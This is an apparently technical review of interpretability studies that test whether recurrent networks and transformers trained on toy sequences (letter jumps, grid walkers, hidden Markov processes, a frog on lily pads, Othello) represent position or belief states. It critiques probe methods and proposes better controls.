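Here R(θ) is the rotation matrix. The right-hand side contains only the difference between the two angles, so measuring every angle from a different origin wouldn't change the result. A probe could read an absolute position from this model's vectors, but the model compares places using only their relative positions. The label "absolute" describes how the model builds its codes, which can't be determined from its predictions.

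### A cache that can add jumps

The withheld jumps don't rule out a transition cache that can combine the transitions it has encountered. In the example, the cache contains the triples ("m", (2, 1), "c") and ("c", (−3, 2), "f") after two steps. Adding the two jumps gives (−1, 3), which leads from "m" to "f", so the reverse jump, (1, −3), leads from "f" to "m". This is the third jump of the sequence, and the cache can predict "m" without having stored that transition.

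Such a cache would also need no more entries than the dictionary, because five transitions that connect all six letters are enough to derive the other 25. Ventura and colleagues' argument about memory therefore applies only to a cache that stores every transition separately.

The network might even predict the withheld jumps by reversal alone. If the program withheld the jump from "c" to "f" but allowed the one from "f" to "c", the network would almost certainly have made the reverse jump within 100 steps and could have used that transition backwards. A stricter test would withhold both directions. It could also make jumps harder to combine by restricting the first 100 steps to a chain of neighbouring letters, A–B–C–D–E–F, and then testing the jump from A to F. A cache would need to combine five transitions, and its accuracy would probably fall with distance along the chain. A dictionary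 would need only one lookup for any distance, although errors in the positions could still add up along the chain.

A cache that combined its transitions without error would be equivalent to a map without an origin. The 99.2% result is therefore evidence that the network has a coherent layout of the scene, but not that it represents positions relative to a fixed point. The coherent layout is still a substantial finding, because the network receives only single letters and jumps.

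### Shared errors and the test for binding

The product of the separate accuracies is the right baseline for the binding test only if errors about the letter and errors about the position are independent. If each separate probe is right 80% of the time, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But suppose the activity is uninformative at one step in five, and both probes fail at exactly those steps. Each is then right 80% of the time, and a joint probe could also score 80%. The joint probe would beat the baseline by 16 percentage points even if the network had no code for combinations of letters and positions.

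Most cases would lie between these extremes. If l and q are the two separate accuracies and ρ is the correlation between being right about the letter and being right about the position, both are right with probability

l × q + ρ √(l(1 − l) q(1 − q))

With two accuracies of 80%, the joint accuracy is 0.64 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors. A modest correlation of 0.25 would raise it from 64% to 68%. Ventura and colleagues report low p-values, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, but shared errors would also produce a reliable excess.

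The amount of data, however, puts the joint probe at a disadvantage. The 500 scenes contain 3,000 letter placements, only about 19 for each of the 156 combinations, so the joint probe has far fewer examples per class than the separate probes, and its task is harder. An excess despite this disadvantage is more impressive than the same excess with equal data, but the problem of shared errors remains.

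The mismatched pairs partly answer the objection. If the activity were just noisier at some steps than at others, errors about the current position would also tend to coincide with errors about the next letter, so the two would occur together more often than the product of their separate rates. They did so only slightly, if at all, so general noise is an unlikely explanation.

They don't exclude errors that affect only the information about one step. In the proposed algorithm, the network first computes the next position and then retrieves the letter stored there. If it gets the next position wrong, it will usually retrieve the wrong letter too, so the two errors would coincide, while the current position could still be correct. Ventura and colleagues found this pattern, which a retrieval process with separate codes for the address and the result could produce.

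How much this matters depends on the meaning of "binding". Ventura and colleagues use the word for an association that allows retrieval, as opposed to the combination of features, such as colour and shape, into a single perceived object. The network's correct predictions already show that it has such an association, since it couldn't otherwise produce the right letter for a new jump. The joint probe was supposed to add evidence that the activity represents the pair itself, but the shared errors need a better control before they can show that.

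That control requires no new training. One can count how often both separate probes are right on the same test example, and use this rate as the baseline instead of the product. If the joint probe still does better, the activity contains information about the combination that the separate probes miss. If the advantage disappears, shared errors were enough to explain it.

### Tests that would separate the reference frames

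A useful first step would be to fit a probe for the current coordinates on the pentagon, or better on many random scenes, and test it on new layouts. A probe that relied on the pentagon's 30 jumps, or on a familiar pattern of surrounding letters, would fail there. Within a single layout, comparing equal jumps from different starts would check whether the probe relies only on the current input. On the grid, the jump one column to the right has four possible starts, so a probe limited to these jumps could reach only 25% accuracy from the input alone. Good results on both tests would show that the network carries its location forward from earlier steps. They would still be compatible with an egocentric map that includes the starting point, because the entry for that point is −p.

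Decoding the absolute position x of a remembered letter, such as the "c", while the network is elsewhere doesn't show that the network stores x. The letter's absolute position is the sum of its relative position r and the network's own position p, so x = r + p. If linear probes can recover any two of these three quantities, adding or subtracting their outputs gives the third.

It is more informative to decode which letter is at a given *place* and check whether the same probe still works when the network moves. This requires two probes on the grid, with different letters in each scene. One identifies the letter in the top left corner, and the other identifies the letter one column to the right of the current location. The experimenters would fit each probe with the network at some positions and test it at others, leaving out steps where the current jump leads to the letter in question, because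 the network is then about to predict it. If the network stores letters under fixed positions, the corner probe should work wherever the network is, and the other should fail at new locations. If the map is egocentric, the results should be reversed. Ventura and colleagues suggest a related method as future work, in which the activity is fitted as a sum of letter codes combined with position codes. Fitting it once with absolute and once with relative positions would test which reference frame the network uses.

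Researchers have changed board states inside networks trained on games, and a similar intervention could show whether this network uses the position that a probe decodes. Suppose the network is at "m" in the example scene, and experimenters change its activity so that the probe returns (2, 1) instead of (0, 0), then give it the jump (−3, 2). This jump leads to an empty place from the true position but to "f" from (2, 1). If the network predicts "f", and its later predictions remain displaced by the same amount, it uses the decoded position to find letters. If the change affects only predictions of "m", the probe has found one entry of an egocentric map. Predicting "f" would be strong evidence that the network uses the decoded position but weaker evidence that it measures this position from a fixed origin, because moving every entry of an egocentric map by (−2, −1) has the same effect as moving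 p by (2, 1).

The network's errors offer a way to distinguish the two records without probes. If the network keeps a single running position that is slightly wrong, its estimates of the direction and distance to every letter will be wrong in the same way. If it shifts each entry separately and imperfectly, each letter will have its own error. To measure these errors, experimenters could stop the network late in a sequence and copy its hidden state several times. They would give each copy a slightly different jump towards the same letter and find the centre of the range of jumps for which the network predicts that letter. The distance between this centre and the true jump is the error for that letter. They would repeat this for the other letters, let the original network move back and forth between two of them for a while, and then measure all the errors again.

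If the network stores fixed positions for the letters and updates a single running position, the errors for all the letters it didn't visit should change by the same amount. Unequal changes would be evidence against this format. Equal changes would favour it, but not conclusively, because an egocentric map that shifts all its entries by the same slightly wrong jump would produce them too.

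## Random walkers on a grid: what accurate prediction requires

In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf trained networks that, unlike the letter-predicting network, have to predict the moves themselves, as in the listener's game. The walks are simple enough that the researchers could calculate the best possible prediction at every step and compare what the networks store with what that prediction requires.

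### Why position and time are enough

In the basic version, each walk starts at (0, 0) and must be at a known endpoint after exactly 20 steps. All walks that meet this condition are equally likely. The probability of a move is therefore the share of the remaining valid walks that begin with it:

P(move) = valid walks from the next square / valid walks from the current square

Both counts depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps remaining, so position and time together are a sufficient statistic.

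Suppose the endpoint is (0, 0) and the walker is at (2, 0) after four steps. There are 130,873,600 ways to get back in the remaining 16 steps. Of these, 41,409,225 begin with "left", so "left" has a probability of 31.6%. "Right" begins 25,050,025 of them (19.1%), and "up" and "down" begin 32,207,175 each (24.6%).

Brenner and colleagues obtain these probabilities from a short formula that uses the diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y. Every move changes both u and v by 1. "Right" raises both, "left" lowers both, "up" raises u and lowers v, and "down" does the reverse. Without obstacles, the changes in u and v are independent of each other, so

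P(move) = ¼ (1 + μ Δu)(1 + ν Δv), with μ = (pᵤ − u)/τ and ν = (pᵥ − v)/τ

Here Δu and Δv are the changes the move makes in u and v, pᵤ and pᵥ are the endpoint's diagonal coordinates, and τ is the number of steps left. In the example, u and v are both 2 and τ is 16, so μ and ν are both −0.125. "Left" has Δu = Δv = −1, so its probability is ¼ × 1.125² = 31.6%.

The formula also shows why the network needs the time as well as the position.

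| Square | Steps taken | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 31.6% | 19.1% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| (2, 0) | 10 | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| (2, 0) | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| (0, 0) | 18 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

At (0, 0) the next-move probabilities are the same at both times, but the possibilities for the rest of the walk differ. With two steps left, the walker must come straight back after its next move, while with 16 left it can wander off. The next-move probabilities therefore contain less information than position and time do, and a network could in principle predict them perfectly at this square without knowing the time.

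### Three walkers

The researchers used three versions of the walk. Walker L, the "looper", returns to (0, 0), as in the example. Walker D ends at either (−4, 0) or (4, 0), with equal probability, and the network has to infer which. If the walker is at (2, 0) after four steps, it has an 87% chance of ending at (4, 0). Position and time determine this probability too, so they are still enough for accurate prediction.

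Walker O returns to (0, 0) but can't enter the four squares (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). These obstacles block "left" and "right" at three squares, (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0). "Up" and "down" are equally likely there because the grid is symmetric. The best next-move prediction is therefore the same at all three squares, although the walks continue differently. The difference is easiest to see with four steps left:

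| Square | Next move | Move after that, if the next is "up" |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | up 50%, down 50% | right 100% |
| (0, 0) | up 50%, down 50% | down 40%, and left, right and up 20% each |
| (2, 0) | up 50%, down 50% | left 100% |

A network that treated the three squares as one would predict the next move just as well but would get the move after that wrong. The obstacles therefore make it possible to test whether a network stores position even where the next token doesn't depend on it.

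The networks read only the first eight moves of each 20-step walk. Training used about 179 million of these eight-move sequences, but only 65,536 different ones are possible, so the networks saw most of them many times. The validation loss covers all of them, weighted by probability, so it measures how well a network has solved the training problem, not whether it can handle new sequences.

### How the transformers compute position

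The researchers trained 36 transformers with one or two layers. All of them came within 0.015% of the best possible loss.

In a transformer, an attention head combines information from earlier steps by taking a weighted average. The first-layer head in these networks weighted all the moves almost equally. It represented the four moves as directions in a plane, with "left" opposite "right" and "up" opposite "down". The average of these directions is the average displacement, (x/t, y/t), where t is the number of moves so far. The head also averaged a code for each step number, which produced a measure of time close to log t. For "right, right, up, left", the average displacement is (1/4, 1/4), and multiplying by t = 4 recovers the position (1, 1).

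Linear probes could recover x/t, y/t and log t from the activity after this attention step. Brenner and colleagues then fitted a regression in the opposite direction, predicting the activity from these three numbers. The regression explained most of the variance (R² between 0.86 and 0.99), so the activity at that point mostly represented position and time.

The researchers calculated these scores on the same data they used to fit the regression. This probably inflates the scores very little, because the regression has only four coefficients for each activation and is fitted to about 200 combinations of position and time. More importantly, the researchers first averaged the activity over all routes that reach the same square at the same time, so the scores don't show how much the activity still depends on the route.

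Networks trained on the three walkers also had nearly the same arrangement of activity after attention. Linear CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only by rotation and overall scale, was between 0.95 and 0.97 across walkers for the well-trained networks. It was at least 0.72 when the comparison included one-layer networks trained on walker O. The feed-forward layer that follows attention then adapted the shared map to each walker's next-move probabilities. In that layer, the similarity between networks trained on walker L and one-layer networks trained on walker O fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

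The map after attention also separated walker O's three ambiguous squares. The researchers attribute this to the architecture, because uniformly averaging the moves discards their order in one step and gives the position with almost no extra computation. Removing the position at a few squares would take more computation.

### Sixty recurrent networks

A recurrent network can't average over earlier moves because it no longer has access to them. To see whether it represents the walk in the same way, the researchers trained 60 GRUs and LSTMs on the same data, with one or two layers and 16 to 256 units per layer.

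They report each loss as a ratio to the best possible loss. These ratios are hard to interpret without a baseline, because tracking position improves the predictions only slightly this early in a walk. A network that always gave each move a probability of 1/4 would score about 1.010 on walker L, by the formula above. The recurrent networks scored between 1.000004 and 1.000008, so they achieved more than 99.9% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

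The small networks can't have memorised a prediction for every sequence. There are 21,844 possible sequences of one to seven moves, yet the smallest LSTM scored 1.000008 on walker L with at most a few thousand weights. The small networks must have compressed the sequences, and the obvious way to do that is to merge the different routes to the same square.

On held-out data, position and time were as easy to decode from the recurrent networks as from the transformers, at least in networks of moderate width. The reverse fit, which predicts the networks' activations from position and time, scored much lower.

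| | Transformers, after attention | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss relative to the best possible | at most 1.00014 | 1.000003 to 1.0025 |
| Position and time decodable | yes | yes |
| Reverse fit from x/t, y/t and log t | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

Brenner and colleagues conclude that the recurrent networks and the transformers track the same position, but the recurrent networks mix it with other variance while the transformers isolate it at a separate stage. All the recurrent networks organised their activity similarly, regardless of cell type, depth or width.

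Part of the gap could come from the choice of x/t and y/t, which match the way attention computes an average. A recurrent network would more naturally keep running totals, x and y. But this explains only a small part of the gap, because if a hidden state contained only x and y, the reverse fit over all reachable combinations of position and time would still be about 0.90.

Once averaged over routes, the activity depends only on position and time, so the unexplained "other variance" must also be a function of position and time. The recurrent networks may represent these two quantities in a more curved form than three linear features can capture. Some of this form reflects the next prediction. Three numbers that determine the next-move log-probabilities accounted for 91% of the variance in the top hidden layer on walker L, but only 43% on walker D and 13% on walker O.

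### What the walkers imply for probes

Decoding accuracy was high in both kinds of network, although they organised their activity differently, so high accuracy can't show that a hidden state is organised around position. This also applies to the letter-predicting network, where the probes only predicted position from activity. A poor fit in the reverse direction, from position to activity, is equally weak evidence that position is unimportant, since a network may need a quantity that accounts for little of its activity. The recurrent networks predicted walkers L and D almost perfectly, which they couldn't have done without computing the position in some form.

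The finding that position can be decoded also needs a better control. The current move can't explain it, because after seven moves of an unrestricted walk, the latest move accounts for only one-seventh of the variance in position. A trace of all seven moves could explain it, and even an untrained network may retain such a trace, but the paper doesn't report an untrained-network baseline.

The experiment can't distinguish a fixed origin from other reference points either. The formula uses the walker's distance from the endpoint, which is always in the same place. A network could therefore store the walker's position relative to the start or to the endpoint, and a linear probe would recover the same position from both.

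Brenner and colleagues did not test the networks on longer walks or on data changed in any other way, so it is unclear whether a recurrent network would keep an accurate total beyond eight moves. They also trained only one network for each configuration and did not intervene on its activity.

### Belief states

The walker's position is never uncertain, because the network reads every move. In many other sequences, the tokens give only partial information about the situation that produced them, so the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each possible situation. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. For Walker D, the predictor's belief state is simple, consisting of the 87% probability that the walker is heading for (4, 0).

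Researchers usually study belief states in hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token with each transition. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows this rule but starts reading at an arbitrary point doesn't know the current place in the cycle. Each new digit rules out some possibilities and changes the probabilities of the others.

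| Digits read | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The general update rule is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where η is the row of current probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that one hidden state emits the token x and moves to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

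After both "1, 0" and "0, 1", the next digit is 0 with probability 1/2. If a 0 follows "1, 0", it is the fixed 0, so the digit after it must be 1. If a 0 follows "0, 1", it is the random digit, so the digit after it must be 0. Likewise, the next token doesn't distinguish Walker O's three squares, but later tokens do.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, as any sufficient statistic for predicting the entire future, so the walker's position and time together also count as a belief state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes the fixed matrix that converts a belief state of a hidden Markov model into next-token probabilities. This conversion loses information when several belief states give the same probabilities, as in the example.

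### Tests on hidden Markov processes

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks contain these belief states. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, calculated the correct belief state for every possible input of up to ten tokens, and looked for a linear map from the network's activity to the belief states.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal pattern inside it. The researchers found the same pattern in a plane of the transformer's 64-dimensional activity. It emerged gradually during training and was still clear when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so it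 couldn't have produced the pattern from arbitrary data.

To test whether a network stores more than it needs to predict the next token, the researchers used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. Mess3 wouldn't work for this test because its next-token probabilities determine the belief state. The distances between the network's representations of the 36 states closely tracked the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

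The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next token. No single layer contained the full set of belief states, so the researchers could read them only by combining the activity of all layers. The final layer can discard the extra distinctions because its output concerns only the next token, so a probe of that layer alone would have missed the result.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the tests to LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks without gates. All had four layers of 64 units and read sequences of eight tokens. Three of the four processes cannot be described exactly by a hidden Markov model with a finite number of states. They can be described compactly with the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it, in which the belief state is a short vector,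 although the data and the networks were classical.

All the architectures represented the compact belief states linearly. The fit was better than for untrained networks or for belief states from an approximation that uses only the last three tokens. In the transformers and LSTMs, the angles between pairs of decoded belief states also matched the true angles, with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. For the two processes in this comparison that have no finite hidden Markov model, the three-token approximation reached an R² of only 0.36 to 0.56.

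The comparison with untrained networks makes this stronger evidence of learning than the grid-walker results. But for two of the four processes, Mess3 and the Bloch Walk, the belief state is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities could pass the test.

A process called FRDN is a better test of whether networks learn surplus state. It has only two tokens, a and b, so one number is enough to give the next-token probabilities, but the belief state takes three numbers to describe. Each "a" resets the belief state, so after the first "a" a predictor only has to know how many b's have followed the latest "a". Riechers and colleagues report that all four architectures represented these belief states better than either baseline. Recurrent networks thus also seem to learn distinctions that they don't need for predicting the next token,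 although the sequences were again only eight tokens long and the researchers didn't intervene on the networks' activity.

### Why networks keep more than the next token needs

There is a simple argument that a recurrent network must keep more information than the next token requires if its later predictions are to be accurate. Cao and Vempala state the property it rests on, that the values of a recurrent network's hidden nodes and the future inputs are enough to compute its output. If two histories lead to the same hidden state, the network will make the same predictions after both, given the same later inputs. If the histories call for different predictions three tokens later, the network will get at least one of them wrong, even if merging the histories had no effect on its prediction of the next token.

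Shai and colleagues derive the general version of this conclusion from a 2001 theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield. To predict each next token as well as possible, a recurrent network must keep all the information about the past that helps predict the entire future. For walker O, the network must therefore distinguish the three squares.

The argument applies only to a network with the lowest possible loss, and it doesn't determine how the network stores the information. A network with slightly higher loss may drop distinctions that rarely matter. The smallest recurrent networks may have done so on walker O, where a one-layer LSTM with 16 units scored 1.0025, compared with 1.00013 for one with 256 units. The two scored almost the same on walker L, which has no obstacles. The small network may have merged squares that it should have kept apart, but it may also have had trouble with the more complicated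 probabilities around the obstacles. Checking whether its errors occur mainly just after the three ambiguous squares would help decide between these explanations.

The argument doesn't directly apply to transformers, because they can recompute the position at any step. Rofin and colleagues attribute the surplus in transformers to the training signal from later errors, which they call "pre-caching", and to the weights shared across steps, which they call "circuit sharing".

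Their experiments show that blocking pre-caching can hurt performance. In one of their toy tasks, the network had to find the tokens that most often followed the token "A", and it couldn't learn this at all without pre-caching. In a small language model trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. But the results of probes for simple grammatical features hardly changed, so the model could learn those features from the next token alone.

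They also trained a transformer on the board game Othello and compared squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that don't. Probes could recover both, but the irrelevant squares less accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each training signal contributed to representing the irrelevant squares. The contribution from next-move prediction was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 2.7), while the intervals for pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) were both above zero. This fits earlier reports that such networks tend to confuse boards with the same legal next moves.

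These two signals also help explain why the transformers in the grid-walker study separated walker O's three squares. In a one-layer transformer, later steps can't use anything the network computes after attention at the current step, so pre-caching for later predictions can't explain the surplus position there. The remaining explanation is circuit sharing, where the network needs the position at most squares and the same weights compute it at every square.

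When a transformer tracks a belief state, its architecture affects how it represents that state. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found intermediate patterns closely related, but not identical, to the belief states of an optimal predictor. They relate the differences to the constraints that a transformer's design places on updating beliefs.

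Rofin and colleagues studied only transformers, but a similar experiment is possible with recurrent networks. Researchers could block the training signal between steps, so that each hidden state is trained only on the error in predicting the next token, and then test whether the network still separates walker O's three squares. If it did, shared weights would be enough to explain the surplus in recurrent networks too. If it merged the squares, the distinction would depend on the training signal from later predictions.

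## Counting steps along a line

The next move is the same from each of Walker O's three ambiguous squares, but later moves differ. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied such positions in one dimension and concluded that networks tend to group them together. They trained each network a little further on a new task and examined how it generalised, rather than decoding position from its activity.

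### A frog on a row of lily pads

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares the set-up to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" with each move. The frog starts on pad 1, at the left end. It can't jump off either end, and it chooses with equal probability among the moves open to it. A listener who hears only the calls can find the frog by counting:

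pad = 1 + number of "right" calls − number of "left" calls

This is path integration along a line. The researchers trained separate networks on rows of two, three, four and five pads. The training data came to 10 million tokens, in sequences of 100 calls.

They compared five architectures. Two are recurrent networks in the usual sense, a simple Elman network and an LSTM, each with two layers. Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, which also carry a fixed-size state from one step to the next. The fifth is a transformer with 12 layers.

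Counting lowers the loss more here than it did for the grid walkers. In the long run, the frog on five pads spends 4/13 of its time on the end pads, where it has two options, and 9/13 on the inner pads, where it has three. A network that always tracks the pad correctly therefore has a loss of (4/13) log 2 + (9/13) log 3, or about 0.974 per call. A network that predicts only from how common each call is has a loss of about 1.093. Counting thus lowers the loss by 11%, whereas tracking position lowered it by only about 1% for walker L.

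Vafa and colleagues checked how well the networks had learned the task by measuring how often a network's most probable call was legal. All five architectures scored 100% on five pads. But "stay" is legal on every pad, so a network that always predicted "stay" would also score 100%. The loss would be a better test of counting.

### Three groups of pads

On five pads, the frog can stay or go right from pad 1, and stay or go left from pad 5. From pads 2, 3 and 4 it can stay or go either way. The legal moves therefore sort the pads into three groups, and a listener only needs to know which group the frog's pad is in to predict the next call as well as possible.

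The group isn't enough to predict the calls after that. Suppose the listener knows only that the frog is on an inner pad, and then hears "right". The frog is now on pad 3, 4 or 5, and the listener can't tell whether it can go right again. Two calls are enough to distinguish any two inner pads. "Right, right" is possible from pads 2 and 3 but not from pad 4, while "left, left" is possible from pads 3 and 4 but not from pad 2. A network that gives each call its correct probability throughout a long sequence must therefore distinguish all five pads. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and other colleagues had used the same principle, that different states allow different continuations, in tests on street maps and games.

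But the count needn't go back to the start of the sequence. Once the leftmost and rightmost pads the frog has visited are four steps apart, they must be the two ends of the line, so the listener can locate the frog without knowing where it began. Perfect predictions would then show that the network tracks which pad the frog is on, but not that it measures position from the starting point.

### How the inductive bias probe works

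An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should generalise according to the states of that world. If it learns that one sequence ending on pad 2 has the label 1, it should give the same label to other sequences that end there. Their inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

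1. Give each pad a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Take 100 sequences, label each with the label of the pad where it ends, and fine-tune the network on them, meaning that its training continues from the pretrained weights.
3. Record the labels that the fine-tuned network predicts for new sequences.
4. Return to the original pretrained network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The researchers then compare predictions for pairs of new sequences. The first score, R-IB, measures the inductive bias towards *respecting* state. It is the share of comparisons in which two sequences that end on the same pad receive the same prediction:

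R-IB = E[ 1(m(Xᵢ) = m(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ) ]

Here m(X) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for sequence X, φ(X) is the pad where X ends, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over pairs of sequences and rounds of fine-tuning. The second score, D-IB, measures the bias towards *distinguishing* state. It is the share of comparisons in which two sequences that end on different pads receive different predictions:

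D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(Xᵢ) = m(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ) ]

A toy example with four sequences and four rounds shows the calculation. In round A, every pad has the label 0. In rounds B, C and D, one pad has the label 0 and the other two have 1; the 0 belongs to pad 2 in round B, pad 4 in round C and pad 5 in round D. An imperfect network makes these predictions:

| Sequence | Final pad | Round A | Round B | Round C | Round D |
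|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: right, right, left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3: right, right, right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: right, right, right, right | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network made two mistakes, on sequences 2 and 3 in round B. Only sequences 1 and 2 end on the same pad, and their predictions match in three of the four rounds, so R-IB is 3/4 = 0.75. For the other five pairs, the predictions match in 11 of 20 comparisons, so D-IB is 1 − 11/20 = 0.45.

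Even a network without errors would have a D-IB of 0.5, because the random labels of two different pads match half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Using 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB would do this, and would turn the toy scores into 0.5 and 0.9. A sentence in the appendix reverses the two ends of the scale, but it also says that larger values are better, as the results tables do.

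Neither score means much without the other. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while one that answers at random has a perfect rescaled D-IB and an R-IB of 0.

### Results on five pads

Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks, fine-tuning them from random weights. The experiments with letters and grid walkers lacked this control.

| Five pads | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
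|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |

Learning to predict the next call raised R-IB in every architecture, and D-IB in all but the transformer. The LSTM did best on both. Assuming the rescaling given above, the LSTM gave the same answer to 89% of pairs that ended on the same pad and to 54% of pairs that ended on different pads, where the ideal is 50%. It had learned something about position that it could apply, imperfectly, to a new task.

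The transformer had the lowest scores on every row of pads, yet Brenner and colleagues could decode position from transformers about as well as from recurrent networks. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the length of the walks, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a poor score on this test as proof that a network has no record of position.

### Do the networks group pads by legal moves?

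Vafa and colleagues suggest that the scores are imperfect because the networks generalise according to the legal next moves instead of the exact state. They test this by splitting D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different pads with the same legal moves (any two of pads 2, 3 and 4) and one for pairs with different legal moves. In the toy table, sequence 3 ends on a different inner pad from sequences 1 and 2, and five of the eight comparisons between it and those sequences match. Six of the twelve comparisons that involve sequence 4 match. The rescaled scores are therefore 0.75 for the first part and 1 for the second.

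The first two rows below show what the two hypotheses predict for a network that makes no other errors.

| Five pads | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| *Groups by exact pad* | 1 | 1 |
| *Groups by legal moves only* | 0 | 1 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.740 | 0.844 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 |

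All five architectures distinguished pads less well when the legal moves were the same. The researchers report that every gap is statistically significant, but the gaps are small. A network that relied only on legal moves would score 0 in the middle column, whereas the LSTM scored 0.873. Random errors can inflate D-IB, but the LSTM's R-IB of 0.782 limits how much they could have done so. The results are consistent with a network that mostly distinguishes the inner pads but sometimes confuses them.

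The distance between pads could also explain the gap. Inner pads are never more than two steps apart, while pads with different legal moves can be up to four steps apart. A network that counted accurately but tended to give neighbouring pads similar labels would show the same pattern. Comparing pads 1 and 2 with pads 2 and 3 would distinguish the two explanations, since both pairs are neighbours but only the second pair has the same legal moves.

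### Why the scores fall on longer rows

The networks' inductive bias was strong on short rows but weakened as the researchers added pads. Chang told MIT that it was "pretty good" with two or three pads but began to diverge from the true state with more.

The legal-move hypothesis predicts the good scores on short rows, because in a row of two or three pads every pad has its own set of legal moves. Grouping by legal moves is then the same as grouping by exact pad, so these scores don't show whether a network counts. The two groupings differ only in rows of four or more pads.

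The random labels also become harder to learn, even for a network that counts perfectly. Suppose the network stores the pad as a single number from 1 to 5. It can easily learn labels such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which require only one cut-off, between pads 2 and 3. The labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 require four cut-offs, so fine-tuning would have to learn a more complicated function of that number. On a row of n pads, only 2n of the 2ⁿ possible labellings require at most one cut-off.

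| Pads | Groups by legal moves | Possible labellings | Labellings with at most one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 10 (31%) |

Fine-tuning can change all of a network's weights, so it isn't limited to single cut-offs. But it uses only 100 examples, and the easy labellings become rarer with each added pad. The decline could therefore reflect how the networks store the count rather than a failure to store one. Scoring the labellings with one cut-off separately from the others would show how much of the decline this explains.

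### Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The state is the whole board, and a network reads only the list of moves. According to the paper's results table, between 99.2% and 99.9% of the pretrained networks' top predictions were legal moves, although the main text at one point gives a figure of about 90%.

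When two Othello games reach the same board, they usually contain the same moves in a different order. A network could exploit this by checking which moves have occurred, without working out the board. The researchers therefore tested the networks on 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders.

| Othello, untrained → pretrained | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on "who has more discs?" |
|---|---|---|---|
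| Simple recurrent network | 0.240 → 0.558 | 0.987 → 0.845 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.506 → 0.649 | 0.672 → 0.448 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.714 → 0.668 | 0.840 → 0.593 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.342 → 0.597 | 0.933 → 0.734 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.490 → 0.590 | 0.936 → 0.732 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

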